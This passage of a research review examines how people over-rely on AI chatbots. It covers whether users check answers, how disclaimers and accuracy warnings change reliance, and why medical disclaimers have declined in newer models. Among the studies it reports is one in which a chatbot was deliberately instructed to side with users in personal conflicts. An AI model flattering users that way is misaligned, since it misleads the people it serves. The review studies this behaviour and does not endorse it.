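With hotel reviews, the messages did not help people correct the AI on the cases it handled badly. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Yet each review was either genuine or fake, so a participant told that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. With more than two possible answers, knowing that the AI was wrong would not be enough to identify the right one, and the user would have to know the subject or look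 elsewhere.

### Who checks when checking is easy

Someone who uses a chatbot at home can usually open a search engine in another tab. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether having this option is enough to prevent overreliance. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose first answer was right for three questions and wrong for three. A button opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

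Eighty-two participants visited at least one non-AI website for each of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. Participants were no more likely to visit one when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look at other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions, which gave them no independent check.

Overreliance persisted even though participants could reach the web with one click. The odds that a participant answered correctly were nearly eight times higher when the chatbot's first answer was right than when it was wrong. The study may understate the problem, because before the analysis Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. They took this as a sign of low effort, but it could equally be a sign of strong reliance.

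The researchers also varied the chatbot's style. It was neutral for half of the participants and warm for the others, with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer, but had no significant effect on how often they checked or how accurate they were. Agreement with wrong answers can rise without accuracy falling, because people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of two other wrong options.

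Warmth probably made people in Yazan and colleagues' study somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, as explanations did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the increase was statistically significant only when the chatbot was wrong, but the estimated effect was almost as large when it was right and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057).

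### Reading and judging a source

Checking more did not reliably produce better answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. People who consulted more AI tools besides the experiment's chatbot were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using other AI tools to verify answers. But the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used these tools more than usual, so people who use several tools may be more accurate for reasons other than the tools.

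Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict or are easy to misread, which helps explain why searching the web did so little. One question was which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia. The chatbot answered Venezuela, and a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so a participant who checked there would have found support for the mistake.

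Good sources do not guarantee that people will answer correctly either. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong and participants opened at least one source, they still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but opened none. The participants who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may explain only part of this difference.

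Outside such experiments, the cited source may not support the answer. Sohn and colleagues cite research suggesting that this is true of about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations, and that even an irrelevant citation can raise trust. A user who opens the source can discover the mismatch, but only if they understand the source well enough.

That kind of judgment seems to matter more than the habit of checking. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with seven terms related to AI, such as "hallucination". Those who knew more of the terms did not check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Knowledge of the subject presumably matters at least as much. If a chatbot says that two drugs are safe together and links to a clinical study, a pharmacist can check whether the study's doses and patients resemble the current case, while the patient may be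 able to confirm only that the study mentions both drugs.

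## Whether disclaimers change reliance

Many chatbots display a fixed disclaimer that their answers may be wrong. A patient who asks whether two drugs are safe together learns nothing about the drugs from it. The disclaimer can prevent a bad decision only if the patient notices it, understands it, believes it matters for this answer, checks the answer and finds the error.

The chances of getting past each of the five steps multiply. If people got past each one 80% of the time, they would find only about a third of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33). The 80% is invented to show how a disclaimer can usually fail even when most people succeed at each step. Some people will also follow the system less without checking its answers, so they will reject some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

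Researchers have tested different steps with different tasks, and their results conflict.

### Noticing the disclaimer

To find out whether people saw a notice, researchers usually ask them afterwards. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people saw a notice before discussing policy issues with a chatbot. Of those who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, 97.8% remembered the label. Of those who saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, 79.1% remembered the disclosure. But 29.5% of the 509 people who saw no notice also reported seeing an AI label.

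False memories of this kind matter most when few people notice a disclaimer. Suppose half of users report seeing one, and 29.5% of those who missed it also say they saw it. Then only about 29% noticed it, since (0.5 − 0.295) / (1 − 0.295) ≈ 0.29.

People can miss a notice even when it appears before they start reading. In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 people a chatbot's answers about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Half first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might be poor. At the end, 55% of all participants failed a question about what they had learned about the chatbot's sources.

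The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It slightly lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity, but by less than the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Findings were much the same among people who answered the question about sources correctly, so inattention alone does not explain the results. People's ratings were far more strongly associated with their existing attitudes toward chatbots than with the disclaimer.

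The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a moderate effect on these ratings, but it cannot show whether a disclaimer protects people from errors. The chatbot's information was correct, so participants had no errors to find, and rating it less credible would have been a mistake. Participants also made no decision, so the experiment could not measure reliance.

### "20% wrong" and "80% correct"

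A vendor can also warn users by giving an accuracy figure. People may respond differently to "wrong 20% of the time" than to "right 80% of the time", even though the two mean the same thing.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 university students to imagine that they were clinicians testing for a fictional disease. The students classified images of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI suggested a label for each of 60 images. It was right on 50 and wrong on the ten images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure.

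On the ten images with wrong labels, students who had read "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those who had read "80% correct" and 29% for those given no figure. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing a system's errors protects people better than emphasizing its accuracy. Their data only partly support this, because the two groups given a figure did not differ significantly. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of these images.

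Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether the framing matters. Vicente and Matute describe work by Kim and Song in which people solved a survival-planning problem with an AI's advice. People who read either figure trusted the AI less and accepted fewer of its recommendations than people who read neither, and which figure they read made no difference. Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that the framing did affect how people used an automated aid, but the participants in that study were looking for a particular letter among other letters.

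Kim and Song's result is compatible with the one clear difference in Vicente and Matute's experiment, which was between showing users an accuracy or error rate and showing them neither. Users can learn from any accuracy rate below 100%, or any error rate above zero, that the system makes mistakes, and this may matter more than which of the two rates they see.

An explicit warning may also reduce the influence of framing. In *Impact of Warning Messages on the Reliance Level on Decision Aids*, Septiari and Goedono gave 78 accounting students a decision aid for an auditing task. Both a weak and a strong warning reduced the effect of positive or negative framing on the students' reliance on the aid. The experiment did not measure overreliance separately, so it cannot show whether the students used the aid better or only more consistently.

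### Believing that the warning applies to this answer

A user can know that a system makes mistakes without doubting the answer on the screen. At the end of the experiment with the two accuracy figures, students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who were shown no figure gave the most accurate estimate, 22.3% when the true rate was 16.7%, yet they had followed more wrong labels than any other group. The "80% correct" group gave the highest estimate, 35%.

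In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute replaced the figures with a general warning. All 198 participants, recruited online, read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. Half of them also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or wrong recommendations. On the images with wrong labels, warned participants made errors 17% of the time, compared with about 30% for unwarned participants.

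Everyone first read something favorable about AI, so the warning may have worked partly by counteracting that message. A disclaimer might have less effect on users who have not just read a recommendation of the system.

A third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI. The benefit of the warning nearly disappeared. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the images with wrong labels and unwarned participants on 35%, not a significant difference. People working alone made errors on only 4% of the same images. Across all 60 images, both groups with AI made about twice as many errors as people without it.

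In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants with AI reported noticing that it made errors, and those who did estimated its error rate at about 20%, which was close to the true rate. Most of them therefore already knew what the warning would have told them. They could also have spotted each error by comparing the amounts of dark and light, but they still followed about a third of the wrong labels.

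Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI. On images of the type that the AI had always mislabelled, error rates were 15% for people who had read the warning, 24% for those who had used the AI without a warning and 6% for those who had never had AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the tendency to copy the AI's mistakes later. They infer this because the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped later.

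Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar result from a study by Spearing and colleagues. A message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false information that AI had generated.

A disclaimer under every answer cannot show which answers are doubtful, and disclaimers that a model adds to only some answers may not mark the dangerous ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested two models on ten fictional cases of acute eye problems. Across the cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers that carried a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would not have helped a patient tell which answers were risky.

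### Deciding to check

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning encourages users to check a chatbot's answers. They showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of answers about travel or services and about poor sleep. For half of the participants, the screenshots also included labels such as "authoritative source A" and a short message that the answer might be incomplete and that they should check it.

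People who saw these additions reported a somewhat stronger intention to check than those who did not (4.72 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale), but almost the same intention to rely on the answer (4.97 against 5.03). More of them also opened an optional panel with information about sources (42% against 27%), though this difference was not quite significant after statistical adjustment.

Opening the panel is the more informative measure because it records what people did. But it tends to overstate how much they checked, since the panel took one tap to open and contained nothing that could confirm or contradict the answer. The first group had also just seen a note that source information could be expanded, which might have made them curious about the panel without making them doubt the answer.

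Yu and colleagues report that trust calibration improved, but they calculated calibration as each person's intention to rely minus their intention to check. A person who intends to check more therefore scores as better calibrated, whether or not the chatbot is right. The experiment included no deliberately wrong answers, so it could not test whether people's caution matched the system's errors.

People's plans to seek a second opinion seem to depend heavily on the chatbot's answer itself. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 chatbot conversations on problems such as chest pain, heartburn and a child's fever. Depending on the conversation, between 50% and 89% said they would seek a second opinion when the answer included a disclaimer, and between about 41% and 88% when it did not.

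The highest figure with a disclaimer was for an answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous. Over three quarters of participants thought this advice was inaccurate, so they may have wanted a second opinion because of the advice rather than the disclaimer. The study cannot separate these two explanations because Denecke and Gabarron did not show the same answer with and without a disclaimer. The disclaimers also differed in wording and strength.

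### Finding the error

The last step depends on what the user can do to check the advice. In Bo and colleagues' experiment with law-school admission questions and jars of beans, one group saw a disclaimer after every piece of advice. It began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem." But the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could verify the advice only by thinking about it again.

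The table shows how often participants followed the advice when they had first given a different answer. For the jars, advice counts as "right" if it was closer to the true number than the participant's own estimate, and as followed if the participant moved more than halfway toward it. A higher ratio of the rate for right advice to the rate for wrong advice means participants were better at telling the two apart.

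| Task | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning questions, no disclaimer | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reasoning questions, disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Jars, no disclaimer | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |

On the reasoning questions, the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio because people relied less on wrong advice without relying less on right advice. They also gained less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice, a difference that did not appear without the disclaimer. For the jars, people relied somewhat less on both kinds of advice, and the ratio barely changed.

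The difference between the tasks makes sense if the disclaimer prompted people to think again, because a reader can recheck whether the suggested answer follows from an argument, but more thought about a jar of beans does not reveal the ones hidden behind the others.

The improvement on the reasoning questions may be partly luck. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio for each of three kinds of intervention, once on the reasoning questions and at three thresholds on the jars. Only one of these twelve comparisons was significant (p = 0.04), and one in twelve would not be surprising even if none of the interventions worked.

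The disclaimer also did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers. People who resisted wrong advice often kept a different wrong answer, which counts as appropriate self-reliance here but would not help someone who needed the right one.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, found that people who saw a warning rated false answers as less accurate than people who did not, but their ratings of true answers were not significantly lower. The study showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from ChatGPT. Six answers were true, six contained small fabrications and six contained large ones. For about half of the participants, every answer carried a warning that responses might contain inaccurate information.

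Many of the fabrications were easy to doubt. In one large fabrication, the model changed a color from white to "a brilliant shade of neon green" and added a claim that space agencies were keeping it secret. A warning may help a reader take such doubts seriously, but a patient might have no reason to doubt a false drug dose.

The effect was also small. The difference in how the warning affected ratings of true and false answers explained about 1% of the relevant variation, compared with 59% for how much of an answer was fabricated. Warned participants disliked more answers but were no less willing to share them. The experiment did not measure any decision that depended on an answer being right.

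### The warning that changed nothing

In the clearest test of a familiar disclaimer, researchers detected no effect. Kıyak and colleagues gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

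The researchers suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could not lower it further. They point to an average weight of advice of 0.15, about half the usual figure in judge-advisor studies. But with two options, a student can only keep the first diagnosis or switch. The average weight is therefore the share of students who switched, which is hard to compare with figures for numerical estimates.

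A rate of about 15% also leaves some room for a decrease, and the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so if 15.3% of students switch without a warning, anywhere from about 8% to 32% might switch with one. This is good evidence that the notice did not have a dramatic effect, but it may still have had a useful one.

The trial measured how readily students took advice, not whether they took wrong advice. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so neither keeping nor changing an answer was clearly a mistake. Even a student who took the warning seriously and reread the case would have found support for ChatGPT's suggestion.

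Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those who did not see it. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). If it is real, the notice made some students engage more with the advice without changing their diagnosis, an effect that a measure of reliance alone would not detect.

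### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in how much people relied on the system to begin with, whether they could see its errors, how the warning was worded, how often it appeared and what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | Reliance without a warning | Could participants see errors? | What the researchers measured | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues | 15% switched to the advice | No, both diagnoses fitted | Decisions | None found |
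| German sunscreen experiment | Not measured | No, the information was correct | Ratings | None of meaningful size |
| Bo and colleagues, reasoning | 56% of wrong advice followed | Sometimes | Decisions | Better discrimination |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | 61% of wrong advice followed | Rarely | Decisions | No clear improvement in discrimination |
| Vicente and Matute, second experiment | Errors on 30% of images with wrong advice | Yes | Decisions | Fewer errors |
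| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | Errors on 35% of images with wrong advice | Yes | Decisions | No significant effect while AI was on |
| Nahar and colleagues | Not measured | Often | Ratings | Lower ratings for false answers only |
| Yu and colleagues | Not measured | No deliberate errors | Intentions and opening a panel | More intention to check |

Low initial reliance might explain the null result among the medical students, who rarely took ChatGPT's advice, but it does not explain the other results. Without a warning, participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment followed slightly more wrong advice than those in the second, so the warning had at least as much room to help, but it helped less. People also relied heavily on the advice about jars, and the disclaimer did not clearly help them tell good advice from bad.

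The effect of a warning seems to depend more on whether people could see the errors. Where a warning helped people treat right and wrong answers differently, they had a way to tell the two apart, such as comparing colors, rereading an argument or noticing an absurd claim. Where it did not, they usually had no way to do so, or there were no errors to find. Vicente and Matute's third experiment is the exception, because the warning did not help even though the errors were as visible as in the second. Being able to see an error may be necessary for a general warning to help, but it is evidently not enough.

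Most of the encouraging results come from people who could have caught the errors on their own. Someone who consults a chatbot because they do not know the subject, such as a patient without medical knowledge, can act on the same warning only by finding another source. None of these experiments recorded whether a warning led people to a real outside source that exposed an error.

The wording of the warnings does little to explain the conflicting results. Vicente and Matute used the same warning in their second and third experiments and got different results. Nahar and colleagues based their warning on ChatGPT's notice at the time, which was about as general as the warning that had no effect on the medical students. Wording may still matter, but testing that would require an experiment that varies only the wording.

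How often a warning appeared also explains little about whether it worked. Vicente and Matute showed their warning once, before the task, and it helped in one experiment but not clearly in the other. Nahar and colleagues attached a warning to all 18 answers, and it had an effect.

The choice of measure matters more, because a warning can change what people say about a system without changing what they do with its answers. The older adults in China intended to check more but not to rely less, and Spearing and colleagues' participants trusted AI less but were still influenced by its false information. A researcher who measured only intentions or general trust would have reported a success in both cases. But the choice of measure cannot explain why ratings changed in Nahar and colleagues' experiment and not in the German one. A better explanation is that only Nahar and colleagues' experiment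 included false answers.

Chance probably explains some of the conflict too. If a general warning has a small benefit, experiments with one or two hundred people will detect it only some of the time. Combining the participants in Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments gives error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it. This rough average suggests a modest benefit on a task where nearly everyone could have avoided the errors by ignoring the AI.

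### Seeing the same warning many times

All of these experiments were short, but people may see a chatbot's disclaimer thousands of times. Their response to it may weaken with repetition, an effect called habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes research by Anderson and colleagues, who scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell significantly as the warnings were repeated.

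People who have learned to ignore warnings in one computer system may also ignore similar ones in another, so a new chatbot's disclaimer might have little effect even on first-time users. The medical students had probably seen ChatGPT's own notice before the trial, whereas Vicente and Matute's participants read an unfamiliar message on a separate screen. This difference could help explain why the first warning failed and the second sometimes worked, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to tell whether it does.

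Ignoring a fixed notice can also be sensible. Users may learn something the first time they read that a chatbot makes mistakes, but they learn nothing new when the same notice appears under every later answer.

Attention to a repeated warning declines more slowly if the warning's appearance changes, and it recovers after a period without the warning. Bo and colleagues caution that the benefit of their disclaimer might not last, and suggest varying where disclaimers appear in a conversation or showing them only when errors are especially likely. Varying disclaimers would help people notice them but would not show which answers to doubt. Showing them only when errors are likely could do both, if the system can predict its errors.

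Experiencing errors may be more effective than either. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation, seeing the aid fail made students more careful than the spoken warning alone did. Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten images because an early failure might have made participants more careful and hidden the effect of the warning.

Disclaimers might also backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports that some people took them as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. This finding is based on comments in a survey of 52 people, which found no significant effect of where the disclaimer appeared.

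### General and specific warnings

In their 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They find it more promising to warn users about where a system tends to fail, though the evidence is limited.

Their conclusion about general warnings rests on only three of the eighteen studies in their table, by Kıyak and colleagues, Bo and colleagues, and Spearing and colleagues. The table omits the experiments by Nahar and colleagues and by Vicente and Matute, whose results were more favorable to warnings. Adding them would make the evidence less negative, but the effects would still be small and unreliable.

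Part of the case for specific warnings is logical. If users have no other way to tell right answers from wrong ones, a warning can help them only if it appears more often with wrong answers. Qazi and colleagues showed physicians traffic-light signals that did this, and the physicians' scores improved. The review relies on a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which tested messages about an AI's frequent errors, but the results were less consistent than the review's summary suggests. It also cites Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people judged a model's accuracy better when its explanations expressed the model's actual confidence.

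A specific warning is not necessarily more useful than a general one. Bo and colleagues also tested highlighting the words that GPT-4o had generated with low probability. On the reasoning questions, people followed wrong advice 38% of the time with highlighting, compared with 56% without it. But they also followed right advice less often (52% against 66%), though this drop was not statistically significant. The plain disclaimer had the better ratio. Highlighting seems to have made people more cautious in general, perhaps because an improbable word is not necessarily false.

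Researchers also know little about how either kind of warning works, because few studies measure whether people check the advice. None of the reviewed studies that measured checking tested a general warning, so the review contains no direct evidence on whether telling people to check a chatbot's answers leads them to do so. Blanchard and colleagues recommend that future studies record attempted and successful checks separately.

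## Disclaimers and the decision to use a system

Outside experiments, a disclaimer can also affect who uses a system. A patient who reads that a chatbot is no substitute for a pharmacist might close it and phone a pharmacist, while another might ignore the notice and ask the chatbot anyway.

If a disclaimer makes some people stop using a system, it can distort measures of reliance. Suppose 50 cautious people would follow a wrong answer 40% of the time and 50 trusting people would follow it 80% of the time, an average of 60%. If the disclaimer drives away half of the cautious people and has no other effect, the average among the remaining users rises to 67%. The disclaimer seems to have increased overreliance, although the number of people who followed the wrong answer fell from 60 to 50.

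### How hidden quality can drive out good systems

People deciding whether to use a system often cannot tell how good it is. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how this can ruin a market, using bad used cars, or "lemons", as his example. Suppose half of AI systems are good and worth $100 to a buyer, and the other half are bad and worth $20. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average, $60. If a good system costs $70 to produce, its seller loses money at that price and leaves the market. Buyers then realize that only bad systems remain and will pay no more than $20.

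In theory, sellers of good systems can prove their quality, and buyers can assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. But Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, point out that AI vendors have reason to publish favorable facts and hide unfavorable ones. A vendor can advertise a high benchmark score without mentioning that the system does badly on unfamiliar cases. A standard disclaimer does little to help buyers tell good systems from bad ones, because vendors of both can write that answers may be wrong.

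### An experimental market for AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose in such a market. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, and participants learned the outcome each time.

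Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and the researchers did not tell participants how many. They also replaced the systems after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

The researchers varied what participants could see about each system. Some saw only its name, some also saw an accuracy score, and others saw both plus a rating of its training data. A third of the lemons had high accuracy scores despite poor data, so participants could identify only two thirds of the lemons from the score. With the data rating as well, they could identify all of them, but the researchers tested this full disclosure only in the market with nine lemons.

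The table shows the expected coins per decision for someone who hands every decision to a system chosen at random from those the available information does not rule out. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people deciding alone would be right 55% of the time, which earns 16.5 coins per decision on average.

| Lemons among ten systems | Names only | Accuracy scores | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
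| Three | 20.3 | 24.2 | Not tested |
| Six | 13.5 | 19.5 | Not tested |
| Nine | 6.8 | 10.1 | 27.0 |

With three lemons, using the systems is worthwhile even without scores. With six, it is worthwhile only with scores, and with nine, only under full disclosure.

Accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people used the systems in any of the three markets. People with and without scores together handed over 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. But people who saw scores chose fewer lemons, and they earned 36 more coins per ten decisions with three lemons and 24 more with six, or about one extra right answer in ten. With nine lemons, the gain of eight coins was not significant.

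Participants without scores learned little from the outcomes. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. They used the systems less when there were more lemons, but the adjustment was too small.

Full disclosure had a much larger effect. In the market with nine lemons, it raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions. But people handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. Keeping the rest cost them an average of 147 coins over the 30 decisions, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected to earn by handing over everything.

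Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust may explain this reluctance. They also mention risk aversion, but that does not fit the payments. Each decision earned either 30 coins or nothing, so even a risk-averse person should have preferred the option more likely to be right.

The experiment tests only the buyers' side of Akerlof's argument, since prices were fixed and no seller could leave. The scores were also truthful, and participants knew how often a lemon would have a high one. Real buyers rarely know how often a bad system scores well on a benchmark. Participants also handed over a decision without seeing the system's answer first, so adopting the system and relying on it were the same act.

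Erlei and colleagues did not test a disclaimer, but their payoffs suggest how one could affect earnings. In the market with six lemons, a general warning that persuaded people to avoid AI altogether would raise their expected earnings from 13.5 coins to 16.5. Accuracy scores would raise expected earnings to 19.5 coins by helping people choose. In the market with three lemons, the same warning would lower expected earnings from 20.3 coins to 16.5, because people would avoid systems that were mostly good.

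### Tests of warnings and willingness to use

There is little direct evidence on whether disclaimers deter people from using a system. The closest experiments asked people what they intended to do, but did not give them a real choice between using a chatbot and going without.

In the largest study, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behavior as justified. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first only identified the chatbot as AI. The second added a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

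The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again for similar questions, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. Even the larger effect is small. A randomly chosen person who saw that warning would be less willing to return than a randomly chosen person who saw no label only about 54% of the time.

The warnings did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right or whether they intended to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change perceptions of the chatbot without reducing its influence. However, the estimated effects on people's belief that they were in the right (0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations) were not much smaller than the effects on willingness to return, so the contrast is less sharp than this conclusion suggests.

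A warning can also make people more willing to use a system. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress and sleep. Some read that it could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that they should contact a professional if their distress was severe. This notice raised intention to use the chatbot from 3.28 to 3.48 on a five-point scale, and from 3.66 to 4.00 among students who also read a promise to protect their privacy.

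The notice also lowered students' ratings of their own risk of overreliance and raised their intention to seek professional help. But the questions about use were about whether students would treat the chatbot as a supplement in appropriate situations, which is close to the advice they had just read in the notice. Their answers may reflect their understanding of the notice more than their intention to use the chatbot.

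The two experiments may have had opposite results because their warnings differed in content. The explicit banners described a fault in the chatbot, whereas the notice to students described a limited but legitimate role for it and told them where else to go. A vendor who adds the second kind of notice may seem more responsible without losing users. Testing this explanation would require trying both kinds of notice on the same chatbot.

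Researchers studying expert systems recognized the problem of adoption early, but their work offers little help with disclaimers. In *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system*, Duan, Edwards and Robins noted that a system's intended users may not use it even if it represents the expertise in its field well. They studied reactions to a system as a whole, so their study cannot isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

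Experiments on product labels show more clearly that specific information affects willingness to use a system. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Patients were more likely to accept the device if the label gave high rather than low accuracy figures, or if it mentioned regulatory approval, a doctor's oversight or an improvement over usual care. These facts raised acceptance by 13% to 18%. Most of them were favorable, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of admitting a weakness, but the accuracy result implies that some patients would reject a poor device if its label were honest.

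The nearest evidence on willingness to pay comes from investing. In an experiment described in IR Magazine, some non-professional investors read a company's forecasts with a 120-word legal disclaimer and others read them without it. Those who saw the disclaimer were less enthusiastic about the company's future results, but both groups valued the company at about the same amount. People might likewise think less of a chatbot after reading a disclaimer and still pay the same subscription. This is only a guess, because valuing a company is different from deciding what to pay for advice.

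### The decline of medical disclaimers

Vendors have had little evidence on how statements about a chatbot's limits affect its use when deciding what their chatbots should say. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that newer models included far fewer medical disclaimers in their answers. In early 2025, they tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions), presenting each question and image three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

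| Year of model's release | Health questions | Medical images |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% (one model) | Not tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 19.6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | No overall figure |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 1.05% |

The 1.05% figure for images cannot be right for all the 2025 models, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The average rate across all four 2025 models is about 10%, roughly half the 2023 figure.

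For health questions, the yearly averages make the decline look more gradual than it was for most models. Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a rate of 57.2%, accounts for most of the 2024 average. The other eight models from that year averaged about 1%.

Disclaimers were never common on some risky subjects. The 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

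When given images, models included disclaimers significantly more often for high-risk cases, such as mammograms suggesting cancer. The disclaimers therefore gave users some information about when to be careful, which users lose when the disclaimers disappear.

### What later studies found

Later studies show that chatbots still often tell people to see a doctor, advice that Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count. In July 2025, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms (*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 2026). Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse, and fewer than 1% contained neither such advice nor a disclaimer. One of the models was Grok 3, which had included no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues'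 test.

A referral may be more useful than a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor, because it directs the user to a better source. In Reis and colleagues' data, the wording of the referral also gave some indication of urgency. Only 15 of the models' 213 answers with advice to seek help urgently were to questions that human raters had judged low in urgency, although such questions made up a third of the total. Ordinary advice to see a doctor was less informative because it appeared in most answers, even to low-urgency questions.

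Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, tested ten models in November 2025, including ChatGPT 5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They counted advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer and found one in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain, but in 28% of answers about images. The image figure comes from just five cases, each shown to all ten models.

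Differences in definition do not explain all of the conflict between studies. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy Hip Surveillance* defined disclaimers much as Sharma and colleagues did, and found explicit ones in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found them in only 1% to 2% of its answers about chest X-rays by late 2024. The prompts, the type of X-ray and perhaps the model version differed. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* also found that medical disclaimers varied by chatbot and by date. The decline Sharma and colleagues measured is probably real for the models and prompts they tested, but it does not mean that chatbots in general have stopped warning people.

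### Why disclaimers might disappear

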